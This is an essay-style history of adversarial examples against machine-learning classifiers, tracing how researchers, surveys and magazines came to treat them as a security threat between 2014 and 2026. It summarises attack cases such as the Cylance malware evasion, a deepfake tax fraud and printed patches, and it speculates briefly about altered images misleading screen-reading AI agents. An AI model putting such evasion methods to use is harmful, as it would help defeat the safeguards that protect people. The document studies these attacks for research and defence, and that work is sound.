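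Real systems can also make queries harder to use than they were in the 2016 experiments on hosted classifiers. Facebook's spam detector, another of the team's case studies, has several layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks that rely on many attempts. The sender doesn't get an immediate answer, and the one that arrives combines the results of different layers. An attacker would therefore have trouble collecting the thousands of labels needed to train a substitute model.

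Surveys of people who build these systems have found similar results. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, and 24 of them (17.3%) said that somebody or something had circumvented one of their AI systems. Only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of these involved inputs that led a trained model to a wrong answer, the category that includes adversarial examples. In one, users sent spam to improve their chances in a job search. The other two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, the closest match to the fears of 2014, but the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

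Practitioners who considered such attacks irrelevant most often said that an outsider could not access the input data (11 replies), that the attack did not fit their use of the model (10), or that nobody would have a motive (7). They doubted that an attacker would have a way in or something to gain, which are two of the premises the security argument needs.

A later survey of 271 practitioners is less reassuring. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) found that all six types of attack they considered, including adversarial examples, were possible against some systems in use. But researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than those systems gave them, and black-box attacks often needed an impractical number of queries. The team still recommended defenses because some attacks need few queries.

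Organizations have mostly worried about other attacks. The 28 organizations interviewed for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) were most concerned about poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. The paper's table of attacks has a count of two for adversarial examples and zero for physical-world ones. These low counts could reflect ignorance as much as good judgment. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) said that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on the subject in six years, while almost 90% of organizations in a recent survey said they were not equipped to protect their models.

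Organizations that don't look for attacks will rarely find any, so the low counts are weak evidence that attacks are rare. The reported cases are somewhat better evidence of how attackers work, because the methods were simple in the cases that somebody examined. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), based on 15 interviews at European start-ups, likewise found evidence of fraud against machine learning systems, which it described as semi-automated.

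### The threat in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks. Most came from ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI kept by the American research organization MITRE, and the rest came from widely cited research. None depended on changing an image in a way people could not see.

The most costly case was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office. The criminals stole people's photographs, used deepfakes (computer-generated imitations) to pass a face recognition check, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. A deepfake has to look like the victim, so it meets the second requirement, but nobody compares it with an unaltered original.

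Another case involved Cylance, a maker of antivirus software. Outsiders worked out which pieces of text its detector associated with harmless programs and added them to malware, which the detector then classified as safe. This is an adversarial example in the broad sense, against a product in use. The altered file only had to keep working. Raff and his co-authors thought that making the model more robust was one of the few good remedies, because anyone could buy the product and study it. In most other cases they preferred simpler measures, such as a second proof of identity.

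They also discussed a printed patch that prevents face recognition when worn on a hat. They objected that anyone watching could see from such an obvious sticker that the wearer is hiding, so it may attract more attention than a bare face. Visibility is a disadvantage for the attacker here, but a patch that looked like an ordinary logo would avoid the problem without being imperceptible.

Whether a defense is worth its cost depends on how often attacks occur. Raff and his co-authors compared an ordinary model of accuracy A with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by z. They assumed that a fraction p of inputs are attacks, that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model makes errors on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

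z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. Few recent robust image classifiers have come that close to ordinary ones. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow said that one defended ImageNet network was preferable to an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks.

However, this result depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs. If an error caused by an attacker costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, then by the same formula the robust model remains the better choice until its accuracy falls to about 47%. Raff and his co-authors accepted that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and named banks and governments among those that should take such attacks seriously.

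In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade software that detects network intrusions. It cites Apruzzese's team for the claim, so it adds little new evidence, and network traffic poses different problems from images.

AI agents that read a screen and act for a user may come closer than the older examples to a case where subtlety matters. An attacker has a reason to hide the change from the user only if the user is watching. A watching user might stop the agent after seeing strange text but ignore a slightly altered picture, and the agent could act before the user realized it had misread the picture. Even then, the picture would only have to look normal, because the user would not have the original to compare it with.

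Raff and his co-authors wrote that as companies improve their ordinary security, an adversarial attack will eventually become the easiest way in.

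## How far opinion had shifted by 2017

By the end of 2016, researchers had fooled commercial classifiers that they could not inspect, and had fooled another classifier through a phone camera. There are signs that people had come to see adversarial examples as a threat rather than a curiosity: early commentators changed their accounts, new research began by assuming an attacker, and news coverage led with misuse. But some of these signs appear too early for the demonstrations to have caused them.

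### Goodfellow's changing emphasis

Goodfellow's views are the easiest to trace, because he co-wrote the 2013 paper and kept publishing on the subject. In December 2014, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, he and his co-authors called the 2013 result an "intriguing discovery". They thought it showed that classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village, a false front that convinces only visitors who stay on the planned route. They were disappointed because many computer vision researchers used distances inside a network to measure how similar two pictures look to people, and this measure must be flawed if the network puts two indistinguishable pictures in different classes.

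An adversary appears in that paper only as part of the mathematics of training. The text does not contain the words "attack" or "security" and cites none of the earlier work on fooling spam filters and malware detectors.

In his 2015 article, Goodfellow answered eight misconceptions and mentioned an attacker in three of the answers. When he explained why adversarial examples matter, he still put improving accuracy ahead of the threat from spammers. But he also rejected the idea that a system could simply refuse to process adversarial examples. His argument, which assumes that someone is attacking the system, was that a spammer would gain something even from a refusal.

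By July 2016, the emphasis had shifted toward security. Kurakin and colleagues, with Goodfellow as second author, wrote in their abstract that adversarial examples "pose security concerns", and they described earlier experiments in terms of their threat models. They also cited the 2004 paper on spam filters by Dalvi and colleagues, which Goodfellow placed first in the timeline in his lecture that October.

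The two papers also treat transfer differently. In 2014, Goodfellow and his co-authors saw it as a puzzle about why different models learn similar weights. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues cited the same 2013 finding to explain why an attacker doesn't need access to the model. Goodfellow had already drawn this conclusion in 2015, before Papernot's group tried such an attack on a company's classifier, so that demonstration can't have first persuaded him.

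In February 2017 Goodfellow, Papernot and four others wrote the OpenAI post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*. It defined adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed" to cause a mistake. It also reused the 2014 example of a panda that a network took for a gibbon, but said that "the attacker" adds the perturbation, whereas in the original caption the researchers add it.

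The post also kept the older view of adversarial examples as a flaw. It called them "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could work on in the short term, because they show that even simple algorithms can behave in ways their designers did not intend. This reason would hold even without attackers, and it is close to what Goodfellow had written in 2014.

Goodfellow's collaborators and employer had also changed, which may explain part of the difference. Kurakin was first author on the camera paper, Papernot worked on computer security, and Goodfellow had moved from Google to OpenAI, which described its goal as building safe AI. His emphasis also moved in more than one direction. In September 2017, he discussed adversarial examples in a talk that also covered fake news and password guessing (Goodfellow, 2017), but the next year he told a workshop on deep learning security that the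 usual contest over small perturbations was not a current security problem.

### Kuper's update

Lindsey Kuper, a programming languages researcher with little background in machine learning, reviewed the camera experiment in a September 2016 post on her blog decomposition.al, *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"*. She already thought adversarial examples had "important implications for computer security", but doubted that attacks would be easy without access to the model.

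She based this on the 2013 test with the two halves of MNIST, in which only 5% to 8% of the examples carried over. She thought plenty of attackers would be happy with that rate. But they would have to train a network of their own, and someone attacking a commercial road sign system would struggle to find training data as similar to the system's own as the two halves of MNIST are to each other.

On 15 November she added an update, having since learned of Papernot's attacks through a substitute model, Liu's work on photographs, the eyeglass frames, and a new experiment in which Kurakin's printed images fooled a phone app that used a different model. She was stunned by how fast the field moved, and wrote that her post had become "obsolete a month later". She thanked three people, including Goodfellow, for pointing out the papers.

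Kuper, a good example of someone whom the demonstrations persuaded, had seen adversarial examples as a security problem all along, but the demonstrations changed her estimate of how much an attacker needs. Some of the evidence had already been available. Papernot's group had posted its first black-box attack in February, about seven months before she wrote, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which she had cited, has a section on transfer that she admitted she hadn't reached. Part of the delay was therefore the time results took to get from one field to another.

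Kuper's doubts were also better founded than the update suggests. A substitute attack needs little training data, but Papernot's group had fooled commercial classifiers only on digits, not on road signs. Kuper had written that an attacker would probably want the classifier to make a specific mistake, and Liu's team had found that specific mistakes rarely transfer from one model to another.

Krakovna (2017) found the same experiments somewhat reassuring. *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017* reported that an example designed to make one model classify it as a crocodile had at most a 4% chance of getting the same label from another model. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the post in May 2017. Krakovna had chosen security as the focus of her report on a general machine learning conference, and she thought that attacks were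 still ahead of defenses but that defenses were starting to catch up. Kuper also treated adversarial examples as a security subject, but the experiments made her think attacks were easier than she had assumed.

### Research that starts from an attacker

The number of papers grew quickly, but most of the growth came after 2017. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Biggio and Roli mentioned more than 150 preprints on the subject from the previous two years. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) put the number since the first survey article at over 3,000. Nicholas Carlini, who had worked on the hidden voice commands, kept a list of papers on adversarial examples that had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. These counts use different rules, so they don't give a reliable growth rate, but the field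 was clearly tiny in 2017 compared with what it became.

The best evidence on timing comes from *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy into 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. Both kinds were rare until about 2015. From around 2016, attack papers outnumbered defense papers every year.

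That fits the idea that the first black-box and camera attacks led to the field's growth. But Zhang's count covers all kinds of attack on AI, including ones that reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, and it includes only papers cited in later reviews. Zhang also gives a reason attack papers might multiply without anyone becoming more worried. An attack paper needs to show only one new failure, while reviewers expect a defense to withstand many attacks.

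Definitions give some indication of how researchers thought about the problem, which counts can't show. In 2014 Goodfellow and his co-authors defined adversarial examples by how the researcher makes them, as inputs with small, "intentionally worst-case" changes. In February 2017 Papernot gave a talk called *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* at Enigma, a security conference. Its summary described adversarial examples as "malicious inputs".

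Methods changed more slowly than definitions. Biggio and Roli complained that researchers still assumed an adversarial example should be as close to the original as possible. That goal suited Szegedy's team, which wanted to know how sensitive a network is. But an attacker who can change an input by a certain amount would do better to make the full change and push the network to be as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Gilmer's review of defense papers also showed that researchers often mentioned an attacker without asking what that attacker would do.

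In March 2016, Popular Science reported that the US Army Research Laboratory had also sponsored at least two of the latest papers, including the one on black-box attacks. Ananthram Swami, a researcher there, said that the army uses data from public sensors it doesn't control, and that an adversary could probably fool the army fairly easily. The army was also interested in autonomous robots and tanks. A spokesperson said that research usually takes more than ten years to reach soldiers.

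Two papers are too few to show a trend in funding. But sponsors normally fund research before it has results, so at least one sponsor may have taken the threat seriously before anyone had demonstrated a black-box attack on a deep network. The money may also have come from a broader security grant whose sponsor did not have adversarial examples in mind.

### What the magazines led with

The March 2016 article in Popular Science opens with Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten toured around Germany in the early 1900s and that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Carl Stumpf found that Hans tapped until the people around him reacted, and kept tapping if he couldn't see them. The article concludes that most artificial intelligence has likewise learned to give correct answers "without truly understanding the information", and is therefore easy to deceive.

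The comparison with Clever Hans combines two readings of the 2013 result, that networks don't understand pictures and that attackers can exploit them. It suits the first much better. An attacker would have had to react deliberately at the wrong number, and nobody was trying to trick Hans. The reactions he watched for did indicate the right answer as long as his audience knew it. He was like the networks that Ilyas and colleagues studied in 2019, which relied on patterns that predict the label but that people wouldn't use.

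The article then describes how an attacker might change what a driverless car sees, make a phone open a web page with malware by playing what sounds like white noise, or get a virus through a firewall. The writer included Bishop's doubts about the attacks on cars but overstated some results. According to the article, researchers who had worked out a hidden model could make it "see anything they wanted", whereas MetaMind's network had classified most of the heavily altered digits as a 4 or an 8. Carlini told the magazine that his hidden voice commands worked more than 90% of the time on every system tested. When his team published its results that August, the success rate for Google's phones, with a loudspeaker and background noise, was 60%.

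The article also says that the Google team waited two years to publish because it wanted to be sure that the attack was possible and "not an anomaly". Szegedy later gave a different account, saying that he set the examples aside until a colleague proposed a joint paper. Both accounts could be partly true, since the 2013 paper did test whether the effect was an accident of one network. But calling the effect an attack applies the concerns of 2016 to a paper that doesn't mention attackers.

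After the camera experiment, Popular Science led with the risk of misuse. Its article *Researchers Have Successfully Tricked A.I. Into Seeing The Wrong Things* mentions a recent crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in the opening paragraph and warns that hackers could force such systems to make harmful decisions. Goodfellow suggested that someone could write a check that looks like $100 to a person and $1,000 to a cash machine. He also said he knew of no such attack in real use.

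Vice covered the same experiment very differently. Its article begins with grainy smartphone photos and says that Google's software often fails on "less-than-perfect pictures". It mentions only in the last sentence that somebody might exploit the weakness. The article also wrongly calls the perturbation "random data".

Both articles reported failure rates of up to 97% for the photographed pictures. But in Kurakin's own results for randomly chosen pictures, the right label was missing from Inception's top five guesses only about a third of the time, even with the largest changes and the method that survived the camera best.

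So the same experiment could produce an article about hackers or one about bad photographs, and what coverage led with depended on the writer as well as the research. In late 2017, *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, MIT CSAIL's news release about a turtle that a network classified as a rifle, began with a terrorist disguising a bomb from airport scanners. MIT CSAIL wrote that people had often seen earlier examples as "an intellectual curiosity". A university has a reason to say this about earlier work when it announces its own, but Graese's team in 2016 and Lu's team in 2017 had also used the word "curiosity". MIT CSAIL also admitted that there was no evidence of anyone using such objects, and that airport scanners use X-rays.

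Quartz reported in late 2017 that the technology companies behind much of the research had publicly done little to secure the AI software they sold. A Facebook spokesperson told Quartz that the company was exploring protection against adversarial examples but hadn't implemented any.

### Whether the demonstrations caused the worry

The articles of May and June 2014 raised concerns about self-driving cars and security devices before anyone had fooled a deep network without its weights or through a camera. Most of that early worry was about accidents, such as a car failing to see a pedestrian. By 2017 the usual example was a person putting stickers on a stop sign. Demonstrations of such attacks supported that change, because they showed that an attacker needs less access than Lipton and others had assumed.

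Security researchers had long seen attacks on machine learning as a security problem. Biggio and Roli called it a misconception that research on such attacks began in 2014. They pointed to the spam filter papers of 2004, a 2007 workshop at a leading machine learning conference, and an annual security workshop that reached its tenth edition in 2017. They had a stake in this argument because they had written some of the earlier work, but the dates support them.

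They also described how two groups reached nearly the same method in 2013 with different aims. Biggio's group wanted to evade detectors of spam and malware. Szegedy's team wanted to find out what networks had learned, so it looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. The team expected to see a different background or a differently shaped object, and was surprised to see almost no difference.

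Biggio and Roli give an example from malware research of a demonstration that did change minds. In 2013 Srndic and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive method worked on only 0.025% of the files. They suspected that the detector's nonlinearity made it robust. Biggio's group then showed that an attacker can fool nonlinear models by following their gradients, and Srndic and Laskov used this method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable. They had considered attackers from the beginning, but this experiment corrected their view of how strong attackers were, much as later experiments corrected Kuper's.

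Some of the apparent shift may therefore have come from a change in who was writing. As security researchers took up deep networks, the average paper would have focused more on attackers even if nobody had changed their mind. They also brought their own vocabulary. Tygar told Popular Science that learning algorithms can handle random noise but not "Byzantine data", a term security researchers use for information that may be deliberately false.

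Companies were also putting machine learning into more products. The Popular Science articles of 2016 mention Tesla's Autopilot, voice assistants and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post racist messages. None was a case of adversarial examples, but they made it easier to imagine harm from a system that strangers can manipulate. A classifier that mistakes a dog for an ostrich is more worrying once similar software steers a car, regardless of what researchers have shown about attacks. Because the products and the demonstrations of attacks arrived in the same years, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the shift in opinion.

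The surviving accounts are also a poor sample of opinion. They come from a few researchers, magazines and blogs, all in English, and mostly from people who found the subject interesting. Someone who dismissed adversarial examples in 2014 and still did in 2017 had little reason to publish that view. Kuper seems to be the only one of these writers who recorded a change of mind as it happened.

### Later accounts of the discovery

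The 2024 ICLR award citation starts with the growing use of neural networks "in real applications" and the need to understand when they might "behave in undesirable ways". It then turns to attacks and defenses. The conference honored the discovery both as a flaw and as the start of a security field, although Biggio and Roli date the field to about ten years before the discovery.

Zhang's 2026 paper introduces the discovery purely as a security matter, an example of concerns that "are no longer hypothetical". Zhang describes it as small changes to "a few pixels" that turn a cat into a dog, although Szegedy's team had changed many pixels by tiny amounts. Zhang concedes that such a mistake "may not sound that harmful" and uses stickers and self-driving cars to explain why it matters.
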